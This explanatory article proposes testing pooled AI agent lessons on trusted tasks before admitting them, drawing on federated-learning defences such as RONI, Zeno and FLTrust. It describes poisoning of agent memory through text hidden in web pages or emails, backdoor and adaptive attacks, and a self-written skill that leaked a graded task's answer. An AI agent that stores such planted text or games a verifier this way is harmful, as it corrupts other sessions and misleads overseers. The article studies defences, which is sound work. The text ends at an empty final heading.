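# Testing Shared Agent Lessons on Trusted Tasks Before Admitting Them

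## Pooled agent lessons and the idea of testing them before sharing

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a terminal or a web browser, so that it can carry out a task in many steps. The underlying model does not change from one task to the next, so what an agent works out during a task, such as how to get a build script to run, is lost unless something records it. Many deployed systems now record it as lessons, which are short pieces of reusable guidance that an agent draws from its work. A lesson is written as text, sometimes with code attached.

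An organisation that runs many copies of an agent can let them share lessons so that each copy doesn't have to rediscover what another has learned. The copies form a fleet, the organisation is the fleet operator, and the store of lessons that every copy can read is the pool. A wrong lesson in the pool also reaches every copy. One possible defence comes from federated learning, a branch of machine learning in which many parties train a model together without fully trusting one another. The operator keeps a small set of trusted tasks, tries each new lesson on them, and admits the lesson only if agents do at least as well with it as without it.

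### From one session to the whole fleet

GitHub (2026) has published an example of a lesson from Copilot, its coding assistant. While reviewing a proposed change, an agent noticed that the same version number appeared in three files. It stored a record with four fields: a subject, a fact (the number must match in all three places), citations to the three lines of code, and a reason (a mismatch can break the integration or cause subtle bugs). Longer lessons are usually packaged as skills. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a folder with one required document of instructions and optional scripts, templates and reference material. Of the public skills that Li and colleagues could download, about 60% consisted of a single file, and the median instruction document was roughly 1,200 tokens long, or a page or two of text.

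Usually the agent decides when to write to its long-term memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four routes into that memory. The agent may save something on an instruction from a user or a document, or save whatever seems relevant under a standing instruction. The system may also summarise a session when it ends or grows too long. In the fourth route, which produces most of what counts as a lesson, the agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure. It may do this after an unfamiliar workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction by the user, or simply a success. The model alone judges whether the episode is worth generalising.

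In other systems, a central process writes the lessons. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects session records from all users and groups them by the skill each session used. A separate agent then compares the successes with the failures and revises the skill, writes a new one, or changes nothing. Anthropic introduced a similar feature, called "dreaming", in May 2026 (*New in Claude Managed Agents*). In it, a scheduled process reviews past sessions and turns recurring mistakes and common workflows into memory.

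Shared lessons are stored simply. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a memory store in the company's hosted agent service is a collection of text documents that appears as a folder inside each session. The agent reads and writes these documents with ordinary file tools, and whatever one session writes becomes visible to the other sessions that share the store. Agents receive stored lessons in one of two ways. Copilot places the most recent memories for a code repository directly in the prompt of a new session. Skill systems generally show the agent a catalogue of short descriptions, and the agent opens the skills that look useful. Either way, the lesson enters the model's context as text, and Dash and colleagues observe that agents then treat it as trusted knowledge.

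Agents benefit from pooling their lessons. In an experiment in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents with a common memory reached a success rate of 0.62 after 50 questions each, while an agent working alone needed 500 questions to reach the same rate. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that lessons gathered with one model remained useful when another model used them. When GitHub compared Copilot with and without memory among its own users, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes with memory and 83% without. GitHub turned the feature on by default for individual subscribers in March 2026, according to its announcement *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026).

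### An invented example: the lock file

To take an ordinary situation, suppose that a fleet of coding agents handles a million tasks a day and one agent submits this lesson to the pool: "if the database is locked, delete the lock file and retry".

A program that is about to write to a database often creates a small file, called a lock, to signal that other programs must wait, and removes it when it has finished. If the program crashes before then, the lock stays behind and the other programs keep waiting. Deleting this stale lock is the right fix, and it had presumably just worked for the agent that wrote the lesson. But if another process is still writing, deleting the lock allows a second process to write at the same time, which can corrupt the data.

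The lesson is correct for the case it came from but leaves out the condition that made it correct. Nobody planted it, and an operator who watched a few agents use it would probably see tasks finish sooner. But at a million tasks a day, a situation that occurs once in a hundred thousand tasks occurs about ten times a day. The lesson causes trigger-conditional harm, meaning harm that occurs only when a particular condition holds.

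### How often lessons help

The lock-file lesson at least does some good. Measurements on real skills suggest that many lessons do very little, and that some immediately and visibly make agents perform worse.

Li and colleagues built 87 tasks in eight fields, from hydrology to finance. Each task has a verifier, the program or judge that scores an agent's attempt, and in this study every verifier is a program. They tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, with and without skills that people had selected and checked. These curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points, but the average pass rate fell on 13 of the 87 tasks.

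On three combinations, they also let the agent write the skills. The agent wrote them in one session without solving the task, then attempted the task in a fresh session with only those skills available.

| Harness and model | No skill | Skill written by the agent | Curated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

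Agents with their own skills scored 8.1 to 11.5 points below agents with none. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the loss was 1.3 points, and surveys such as *SoK* (2026) still cite figures from that version.

Bad advice explains only part of the deficit. Among the Codex and Gemini CLI runs that Li and colleagues examined closely, ten of twelve never opened or even mentioned the skills. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skills used up effort that should have gone into the task. In one case of bad advice, for a task on three-dimensional scans, an agent's skill stated as a "critical gotcha" that the coordinates were in millimetres, and the agents that followed it submitted a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. Even this case is not clear-cut, since a later patch made the verifier accept the millimetre reading too. The set-up also differs from a working fleet, where an agent writes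 a lesson after doing the job and has at least seen something succeed. The experiment is a reason to be wary of unchecked self-written guidance, but it is weak evidence of how much harm such guidance would do in a real pool.

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring how much a randomly chosen skill helps. It tested 98 public software engineering skills, each on ten tasks derived from the skill's own instructions. It ran every task once with the skill and once without it under each of four combinations of model and harness, for a total of 3,920 pairs of runs. The average score was 76.6% without the skills and 76.9% with them. Four skills helped significantly, two did significant harm, and 92 had no statistically significant effect. With ten tasks per skill, the lack of a significant effect doesn't show that those 92 skills had no effect.

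Some of the damage came from sound advice. One skill's template for automated build workflows put the files in the directory where GitHub normally expects them, but the task named a different directory. Without the skill, the agent followed the task and passed all 16 checks, but with it, the agent copied the template's location and failed 14. Another skill, on asynchronous programming in Python, lowered the average score from 83.2% to 66.2%. Effects also depended heavily on the set-up. When the same model ran under two harnesses, 40 of the 98 skills helped under one and hurt under the other.

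Selection explains a good part of the difference between the 16.6-point gain that Li and colleagues found and the 0.3-point gain that Han and colleagues found. Li and colleagues drew their skills from the best-rated quarter of those available, and their reviewers rejected tasks on which the skill made no measurable difference. Han and colleagues did not filter skills by whether they worked. Their agents also started from a much higher score, which left less room to improve. A pool that agents fill themselves has had no such selection either, so an operator should probably expect a gain closer to 0.3 points than to 16.6.

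### No check between writing and storing

Few systems seem to make that selection before storing a lesson. Dash and colleagues list this gap among nine structural weaknesses of agent memory, noting that systems typically store whatever the model decides to write without validating it. They make the same point separately about skills, using Nous Research's agent Hermes as their case. Nous Research's *Skills System* describes an approval step for skill writes in Hermes, but it applies only when the user has switched it on. Dash and colleagues base their claims on an analysis of how current agents work, without counting how many products have the gap, and they don't cover stores shared by several users.

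The research literature shows the same tendency. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) sorts 435 works on persistent agent memory by the stages they address. Retrieval appears in 269, writing in 200 and validation in 87, and most of those 87 treat validation indirectly, as a filter at the time of reading. Because these are counts of papers, they reflect what researchers study more than what companies run.

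Commercial systems offer other kinds of control. Anthropic's memory stores accept writes by default, and Anthropic warns that this could let in an attacker's text, which later sessions would read as trusted memory. Operators can make a store read-only, and Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log and a way to restore earlier versions. With dreaming, developers can let changes happen automatically or review each one first. A log helps after the damage is done, and a reviewer who reads the lock-file lesson may well approve it. *OpenKAGE* (2026), a research system in which a group of agents merges its written experience, admits unconfirmed claims that other agents may later corroborate.

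GitHub's agents check each memory when they read it, looking up the cited lines of code before relying on it. GitHub considered a separate service to curate memories but judged it too complex and expensive at its scale. When GitHub planted false memories that contradicted the code, the agents caught them in every test. This design is sensible for statements about code but does much less for advice. "Delete the lock file and retry" could cite a real file and line without contradicting anything in the code.

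### What federated learning offers

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with many clients, such as phones or hospitals that cannot release patient records. A central server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains it on its own data and sends back the changes to the model. The server combines these changes and begins another round.

A client's update is the change it returns, a vector with one number for each model parameter. If a client receives parameters *w* and finishes with *w*ᵢ, its update is *g*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ − *w*. The simplest server adds the average of *n* updates, so the new model is *w* + (*g*₁ + … + *g*ₙ)/*n*. This server doesn't check the updates, so one client that sends a large enough vector can pull the average almost anywhere. A lesson plays a similar role in a fleet of agents. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) treats demonstrations, procedures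 and rules as things federated agents can exchange. Lessons are readable, unlike updates, but there is no obvious way to average them.

Poisoning means deliberately corrupting what a system learns from. In federated learning, an attacker who controls some clients can tamper with their data or make up a harmful update. With agents, as Dash and colleagues describe it, the attacker hides text in a web page, email or document that an agent will read, and the agent writes it to memory. One successful write is enough to affect later sessions. Their attacks on two agent systems had an average success rate of about 50%. The lock-file lesson is not poisoning, because nobody meant harm, but testing only a lesson's effects does not require knowing anyone's intent.

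A trusted set is a small collection of clean examples or tasks that the server or operator holds and tests contributions against. (In FLTrust, a federated method that weights each update by its agreement with one the server computes itself, this set is called the root dataset.) For a fleet, the set consists of held-out tasks with verifiers, and these tasks must be kept separate from the work that produced the lesson. In one of the few cases where Li and colleagues found that a self-written skill beat the curated one, its author had worked inside the graded environment, and the skill gave away the answer by listing the components that needed fixing.

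The proposal is to test each lesson before sharing it. The operator keeps a new lesson out of the pool while running paired trials, in which the same agent attempts the same trusted task with and without the lesson. The average change in score is the lesson's lift, and the procedure that uses this evidence to decide whether to admit the lesson is the gate. The number of lessons admitted depends heavily on how the gate treats those with no visible effect. If "as well or better" means "not significantly worse", the gate would admit 96 of the 98 skills that Han and colleagues tested. If the gate required a significant improvement, it would admit four.

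Parts of this approach already exist. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) reports that some public skill registries have begun to require a with-and-without test before they list or sign a skill. SkillClaw runs the old and new versions of a skill overnight on tasks from the day's sessions, and releases the new one only if a model judges its results better. Ma and colleagues tried this in a simulation with eight users over six days. Because the test tasks come from the same sessions as the revisions, anyone who can influence those sessions can influence both the skill and its test. A trusted set of tasks would keep them from influencing the test, but the operator has to build the tasks, and they show only what a lesson does in the situations they contain, so the lock-file lesson would pass if every lock in them were stale.

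## Rejecting contributions by their measured effect on trusted data

The idea of trying a contribution and measuring what changes predates federated learning. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, used it to protect SpamBayes, a filter that learns from emails labelled as spam or legitimate. SpamBayes scores every word by how often it has appeared in each kind of email, and combines these scores to judge a new message. An organisation that regularly retrains the filter on its incoming mail also trains it on any emails an attacker sends.

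In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails that contain an entire English dictionary, 98,568 words in one version. The filter learns these emails as spam, so it treats every word in them as stronger evidence of spam and blocks ordinary mail that uses the same words. About a hundred such emails in a training set of 10,000 made the filter useless to most people. A version built from the most common words in online discussion groups caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. Checking the labels would not have helped, because the attack emails were correctly labeled as spam.

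Nelson and colleagues built a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. For each new email, it draws 20 messages for training and 50 for testing from the mail that the filter started with. It trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new email, then compares their mistakes on the 50 test messages. It does this five times, with fresh draws each time, and averages the difference. If the new email makes the filter much worse, RONI leaves it out of the training data.

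Nelson and colleagues tried RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. It caught every attack email and flagged none of the ordinary ones. On average, each attack email made the filter stop recognising at least 6.8 of the roughly 25 legitimate messages in the test set. For the most harmful ordinary message, the figure was 4.4. A rule that admitted only harmless emails would therefore have rejected some ordinary ones. The threshold had to lie between 4.4 and 6.8, a range Nelson and colleagues identified using the same messages they were testing. The training set of 20 emails also made the test more sensitive, since one email has far more influence among 20 than among 10,000. The researchers described the experiment as preliminary.

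### From emails to model updates

A federated server has no access to its clients' data, so it can't test individual training examples. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) instead applied the test to the models clients send. They had first devised attacks on aggregation rules meant to withstand malicious clients by comparing the clients' models with one another. The trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest, the median rule takes the median of each parameter, and Krum picks the one client's model closest to its neighbours. In each round, the attacker's clients sent models designed to push the global model in the opposite direction from the one it would have taken without the attack.

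The defence builds the global model twice for each client, once with that client's model and once without it, and compares the two versions' error rates on a small validation set. The server then drops the *c* clients whose inclusion raises the error most and aggregates the rest. It must know *c*, an upper limit on the number of attackers, in advance. Fang and colleagues called this method error-rate-based rejection. Loss-function-based rejection works the same way but compares the loss, a continuous measure of how far the model's predictions are from the correct answers. They also tried removing every client that either method would drop.

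They tested these defences with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The validation set had 100 images. The table gives the final model's error rate in the five combinations where the attack did damage.

| Aggregation rule | Rule the attack was designed for | No attack | Attack, no rejection | Rejection by error rate | Rejection by loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
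| Krum | Krum | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Median | Krum | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Rejection by loss completely undid the attack designed for the trimmed mean. Rejection by error rate did much less, probably because the error rate on 100 images can change only in steps of 0.01, and leaving out one client in a hundred often changes no answers. In seven of the fifteen results with a defence, the error was higher than with no defence. Fang and colleagues attributed this to the defences removing honest clients' models. They also warned that the defences slow learning from new data, since a model trained on it can look malicious.

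Krum stayed badly damaged under every defence, probably because the attacker's models were close copies of one another. If the server leaves one copy out, Krum selects another, so the error hardly changes and no single copy appears harmful.

### Zeno's score

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno*, avoided this problem by testing each update alone. Zeno is a method for distributed training, in which a server divides the computation among many machines, called workers. Each worker sends a gradient, which points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and the server moves the model a small step the other way. For a current model *x*, a worker's gradient *u* and a step size γ, the score is

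score(*u*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − γ*u*) − ρ‖*u*‖²

where *f* is the average loss on a small batch of trusted examples. The first two terms measure how far the loss falls if the server applies this update and no other. The last term is a penalty on the update's squared length, with a weight ρ that the server chooses. Xie and colleagues included it because a small faulty update does less harm and is easier for honest updates to cancel. With *m* workers, the server discards the *b* updates with the lowest scores and averages the remaining *m* − *b*. The number *b* must be at least as large as the number of faulty workers, *q*.

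In a small invented example, the model is a single number, *x* = 2, and the loss on the trusted batch is *x*². The current loss and the correct gradient are both 4. The example uses γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.005, with two honest workers and three faulty ones.

| Worker | Update *u* | Model after this update | Loss | Fall in loss | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 0.125 | 1.625 |
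| Honest | 4 | 1.6 | 2.56 | 1.44 | 0.08 | 1.36 |
| Faulty | 1 | 1.9 | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.005 | 0.385 |
| Faulty | −30 | 5 | 25 | −21 | 4.5 | −25.5 |
| Faulty | −40 | 6 | 36 | −32 | 8 | −40 |

The plain average of all five updates is −12, which moves the model to 3.2 and raises the loss from 4 to 10.24. With *b* = 3, Zeno averages only the top two updates, and the loss falls to 2.40. With *b* = 2, it also includes one faulty update, but that update is mild and the loss still falls, to 2.78. With *b* = 1, it also includes the update of −30, and the loss rises to 6.25.

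### One honest worker and a late draw

In this example, Zeno works even though most workers are faulty. Krum and the trimmed mean don't protect against this, because they compare updates with one another, so a faulty majority can determine which updates look normal.

Xie and colleagues showed that Zeno needs only one honest worker. The *i*-th best of all the updates scores at least as high as the *i*-th best honest one, because the full ranking includes every honest update. So if *b* is at least *q*, each update that Zeno averages can be paired with an honest one that scored no better. If only one worker is honest, *b* has to be *m* − 1, and the server applies only the top update. That update is either the honest one or one that scored at least as well on the trusted batch.

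This reasoning fails if a faulty worker can tailor its update to the batch. Zeno's server therefore draws new test examples in every round, after all the updates have arrived. An attacker may know what kind of data the server uses, but not which examples will decide the score. Hidden variants of test tasks serve the same purpose for agent skills. A fleet operator with a few dozen trusted tasks would find this protection harder to maintain, because it would soon have to reuse them.

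However, a late draw doesn't make the winning scores unbiased. *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) identifies an error in Zeno's convergence proof. The proof treats the loss on the trusted batch after the update as an unbiased estimate of the true loss, even though the server used the same batch to choose the update. Some updates win partly by luck, so their scores on that batch are too high. Xie and colleagues had relied on the proof to conclude that a single test example is enough in theory, so that conclusion is no longer supported. Molodtsov and colleagues' analysis of their own method still has an error term, which shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of trusted examples. An operator who tests many lessons, keeps the best and reports their lift from the same runs would make the same mistake as Zeno's proof.

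Zeno nevertheless did well in experiments. Xie and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs, with 20 workers and only four trusted images per round. When no worker was faulty, Zeno learned about as fast as plain averaging. When 8 workers trained on wrong labels, Zeno performed about as well as Krum, and with 12 it did much better than Krum, the median and plain averaging. In a harsher test, the faulty workers all sent the same reversed gradient, and with 12 of them, training failed catastrophically under every method except Zeno. With 8, plain averaging also did well, because the reversed gradients had normal size and the honest majority cancelled them. The runs with 12 faulty workers are therefore better evidence for Zeno.

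Zeno also made reasonable progress when each worker held different data. But in that experiment the server could draw its test images from the whole dataset, which Molodtsov and colleagues consider unrealistic for federated learning.

### Guessing the number of attackers

Both Zeno and the rejection methods of Fang and colleagues depend on a guess at the number of attackers. Molodtsov and colleagues measured how a wrong guess affects a model trained on heart recordings from five hospitals to detect atrial fibrillation. They scored the model by the geometric mean of its sensitivity and specificity, where 1 is perfect. When three of the five hospitals sent updates based on wrong labels, Zeno scored 0.014 with the guess *b* set to 2, 0.950 with *b* = 3 and 0.735 with *b* = 4. A correct guess was not always enough. Against two attackers who disguised their updates to resemble the majority's,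 Zeno scored 0.010 with *b* = 2 and 0.946 with *b* = 3.

Their own method, BANT, weights each update by its share of the total fall in loss on the trusted data, without using *b*. It blends this weight with the client's earlier weights and ignores any update that raises the loss in the current round. BANT scored 0.956 in the test with three attackers, using 100 trusted recordings from a public collection.

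*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) still accepts or rejects each client's model outright, but the number rejected depends on the scores. The server computes each model's loss on trusted data, splits the models into a low-loss group and a high-loss group, and averages only the low-loss group. With five of ten clients training on wrong labels, the final model classified 98.4% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 36.7% under plain averaging. All the clients had similar data, which makes a high loss a much better sign of an attack than it would be among clients with different data.

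A fixed rejection quota would make little sense for a pool of lessons. Zeno discards *b* updates in every round even if all the workers are honest, but those workers can contribute again in the next round. A gate has to judge each lesson on its own evidence, so it needs a threshold, as RONI did.

### Honest contributions that look harmful

The threshold is hard to set when honest contributors differ. Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, argue against rejecting every update that lowers accuracy on the trusted set, because a client with unusual data can send an update that lowers accuracy on its own but helps when combined with others. Their server measures each update's change in accuracy on 1,000 held-out images and compares it with the median change among that round's clients. It rejects an update if its change falls far below the median, or if its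 direction and size differ too much from the other clients' updates.

They tested this on MNIST with 50 clients, a fifth of which trained on wrong labels. When the clients' data differed moderately, the server rejected 95.8% of malicious updates and kept 90.3% of honest ones. When the data differed severely, those figures fell to 88.6% and 76.9%. In the severe case, a variant that accepted every update but gave less weight to untrusted clients produced a slightly more accurate model (96.4% compared with 95.3%). Rejection also discarded useful information from honest clients. Comparing clients with their peers gives up one of Zeno's main advantages, since the median is unreliable if most of the clients in a round are malicious.

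*Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* (2026) describes a system that can request further validation or a human review before quarantining a doubtful update. In simulations with devices fitted to vehicles, the system wrongly quarantined 2.6% of normal updates. A genuine change in conditions, such as a heatwave that affects temperature and voltage readings, could also delay an honest contribution. A gate for lessons could request the same checks when a lesson from an unusual kind of work seems to worsen results on the trusted tasks.

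### The trusted data and the measured effect

A trusted set can be small if the method uses it sparingly. Molodtsov and colleagues varied the trusted set from 100 to 1,000 images on CIFAR-10, and BANT learned steadily at every size. AutoBANT, a variant that searches for the combination of weights with the lowest loss on the trusted images, failed completely with 100 images and was unstable with up to 200, largely because it was overfitting to them. Repeatedly rewriting a lesson until it passes a small set of trusted tasks risks similar overfitting.

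Other recent papers question whether the server can have suitable data. *FL-OA* (2026) criticises earlier defences for assuming that the server holds a clean dataset, and builds on a design in which an outside auditor holds it. It also notes that the auditor's data may differ from the clients'. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) divides clients into groups with similar data and computes trust separately within each group. A fleet could similarly test a database lesson on database tasks, although a lesson that every agent can read will also reach agents doing other work.

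The measured effect also depends on how the server combines contributions. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) studied scores that federated projects use to divide rewards, including the difference in a model's performance with and without one client. They found that switching from plain averaging to a more robust aggregation rule could change the scores substantially. Malicious clients could also raise their own scores or lower a chosen rival's. The effects of the skills that Han and colleagues tested were similarly sensitive to the harness. An operator who changes the model or the harness would therefore need to measure a lesson's lift again.

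These methods measure only effects that show up on the trusted examples. RONI could not distinguish ordinary spam from emails aimed at one particular future message. Zeno's guarantee for a single honest worker requires the trusted batch to represent the data on which the model should do well. The methods also miss benefits that don't show up on the trusted examples, which is one reason they disadvantage honest clients with unusual data. For example, if a server's trusted heart recordings all came from adults, the server would give the same score to two updates of equal size that differed only in how they affected the model's performance on children's recordings.

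## FLTrust: weighting contributions by agreement with the server's own update

A server can also use trusted data without measuring the effect of any update. In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server trains on the data as if it were another client, then weights each client's update by how closely its direction matches that of the server's own update. Cao and Fang had both worked on the earlier rejection methods, which they now judged ineffective in many cases.

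"FLTrust: Byzantine-robust Federated Learning via Trust Bootstrapping" argues that Krum, the trimmed mean and the median give the server no fixed reference for judging the clients. FLTrust uses the server's own update as that reference.

### How a round works

While the clients compute their updates *g*ᵢ as usual, the server computes its own update, *g*₀, by training on its trusted set from the same parameters *w* with the same settings.

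The server then gives each client a trust score, based on the cosine similarity between *g*ᵢ and *g*₀. This is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. FLTrust sets negative values to zero:

*s*ᵢ = max(0, (*g*ᵢ · *g*₀) / (‖*g*ᵢ‖ ‖*g*₀‖))

Next, the server stretches or shrinks every update to the length of *g*₀:

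*ḡ*ᵢ = (‖*g*₀‖ / ‖*g*ᵢ‖) *g*ᵢ

Finally, it averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their scores, and moves the model by that average times a learning rate α:

*g* = (*s*₁*ḡ*₁ + … + *s*ₙ*ḡ*ₙ) / (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ)

new model = *w* + α*g*

The server's own update supplies only the direction for the comparison and the length for the rescaling, and is left out of the average. Unlike Zeno, FLTrust doesn't need a guess at the number of attackers. If every score is zero, the formula is undefined, and the implementation in *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) applies *g*₀ itself.

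In an invented example with two parameters, the server's update is *g*₀ = (3, 4), which has length 5, and four clients send updates.

| Client's update | Length | Cosine with *g*₀ | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 10 | 1 | 1 | (3, 4) |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | (5, 0) |
| (4, −3) | 5 | 0 | 0 | (4, −3) |
| (−30, −40) | 50 | −1 | 0 | (−3, −4) |

The scores add up to 1.6, so the aggregate is (1 × (3, 4) + 0.6 × (5, 0)) / 1.6 = (3.75, 2.5). A plain average of the four updates would be (−3.75, −8.75), nearly the reverse of the server's direction, because the last client's update is so long.

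The client that sent (4, −3) may well be honest but hold unusual data, an objection that Rassou and Gonzalez raise to FLTrust.

Every update with a nonzero score has the same length as *g*₀ and points less than 90 degrees away from it. The aggregate therefore can't be longer than *g*₀, and it always moves the model at least slightly in the server's direction, however many clients are malicious. But the scores are divided by their total, so only their relative sizes matter. If all four clients sent (4.03, −2.96), each would score only about 0.01 but get a weight of one quarter, and the server would take a full-length step almost perpendicular to *g*₀.

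### Results against other aggregation rules

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets. Two were versions of MNIST. Clients had similar data in one and different mixtures of digits in the other, MNIST-0.5. The remaining four were Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, images of colorectal tissue, and motion-sensor records from 30 smartphone users. Most tests had 100 clients. By default, a fifth of the clients were malicious and the trusted set had 100 examples, drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data. The researchers gave Krum and the trimmed mean the exact number of malicious clients, which a real server would not know.

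The attacks included training on wrong labels and the attacks that Fang and colleagues had designed for Krum and the trimmed mean. Another attack planted a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger is present, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Cao and colleagues also built an adaptive attack against FLTrust, in which the attacker knows *g*₀ and every honest update and searches for malicious updates that push the aggregate as far as possible from what it would otherwise be.

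The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would give 0.90.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Wrong labels | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Designed for Krum | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Designed for trimmed mean | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Adaptive | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
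| Backdoor | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Backdoor success rate | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

Under the attacks meant to lower accuracy, FLTrust's error was at most 0.04 higher than plain averaging's error with no attack, on all six datasets. The backdoor's success rate was at most 0.03. On MNIST-0.5, FLTrust withstood the older attacks even when 90% of the clients were malicious. Under the adaptive attack, it withstood roughly 40% to 60% malicious clients, depending on the dataset.

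The adaptive attack is a less severe test than its name suggests. Its search for malicious updates started from the attack designed for the trimmed mean, and on every dataset FLTrust's error was the same to two decimal places under both attacks. Either FLTrust leaves an attacker little to gain, or the search was too weak to find a stronger attack. Cao and colleagues acknowledged that stronger attacks might exist.

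FLTrust's results on CIFAR-10 are better evidence than its results on MNIST, which Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) call "intrinsically robust" in *Decoding FL Defenses*. They reviewed 50 papers on federated defences and found that about 30% used only MNIST and 40% used simplistic attacks.

### What each part contributes

Cao and colleagues also changed or removed parts of FLTrust and repeated the attacks on MNIST-0.5. The table gives the error rates.

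| Variant | No attack | Wrong labels | Designed for Krum | Designed for trimmed mean | Adaptive | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Server trains alone | 0.21 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Server's update joins the average | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| Negative scores kept | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
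| Only long updates rescaled | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Training on the 100 trusted examples alone gave an error of 0.21, about four times that of full FLTrust. So a trusted set far too small to train an accurate model by itself was still good enough to judge the clients' updates.

Setting negative scores to zero is the most important step. Without it, the model was no better than guessing under most attacks, and its error rose to 0.28 even with no attack. The invented example suggests why. If the reversed update keeps its score of −1, the scores add to only 0.6, and the aggregate becomes about (15, 13.3), four times as long as *g*₀. If a second client sends the same reversed update, the scores add to −0.4, and the aggregate becomes (−30, −30), which points the wrong way.

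Rescaling made little difference except under the backdoor attack, in which malicious clients greatly enlarge their updates. Without rescaling, that attack ruined the model. Cao and colleagues also defended scaling up short updates, because they expected those to come mostly from honest clients. Scaling them up changed the error by no more than 0.01, so it is unclear whether this helped.

Adding the server's own update to the average, with a score of 1, increased the error. Cao and colleagues attributed this to the small trusted set reducing the weight given to honest clients, but that doesn't obviously explain an error of 0.94 under the adaptive attack.

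### The convergence theorem

Cao and colleagues also proved a bound on the distance between the model after *t* rounds, *w*ₜ, and the best possible parameters, *ŵ*. With high probability,

‖*w*ₜ − *ŵ*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)ᵗ ‖*w*₀ − *ŵ*‖ + 12αΔ₁/ρ

where ρ = 1 − (√(1 − μ²/(4*L*²)) + 24αΔ₂ + 2α*L*).

Here *w*₀ is the starting model, and μ and *L* are lower and upper limits on the curvature of the loss. The terms Δ₁ and Δ₂ reflect sampling error in the trusted set and shrink as that set grows. The bound holds for any number of malicious clients.

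The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The expected loss is strongly convex, which means it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The losses of neural networks, which Cao and colleagues used in five of their six tests, do not have this shape.
- The gradients vary only to a limited extent from one sample of data to another.
- The trusted set and every client's data are independent samples from one distribution. This excludes clients with different kinds of data.
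- The server and the clients each take a single training step per round.

Even under these assumptions, the theorem does not show that FLTrust converges. The first term of the bound shrinks over time only if 1 − ρ is less than 1. The proof sets α to μ/(2*L*²), so the 2αL term in 1 − ρ equals μ/*L*. Adding the √(1 − μ²/(4*L*²)) term always brings the sum above 1, since μ is positive and no larger than *L*. If μ is half of *L*, for example, the sum is about 1.47. The bound therefore grows with every round. No other learning rate would fix the argument, because the proof allows the aggregate to differ from the true gradient by twice the gradient's length, which is enough to reverse a step.

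Tighter algebra would not fix the problem, because if every client sends almost sideways updates like the (4.03, −2.96) above, the model can drift away from the best parameters round after round, even with perfect trusted data. The case for FLTrust therefore rests on experiments.

### Independent tests

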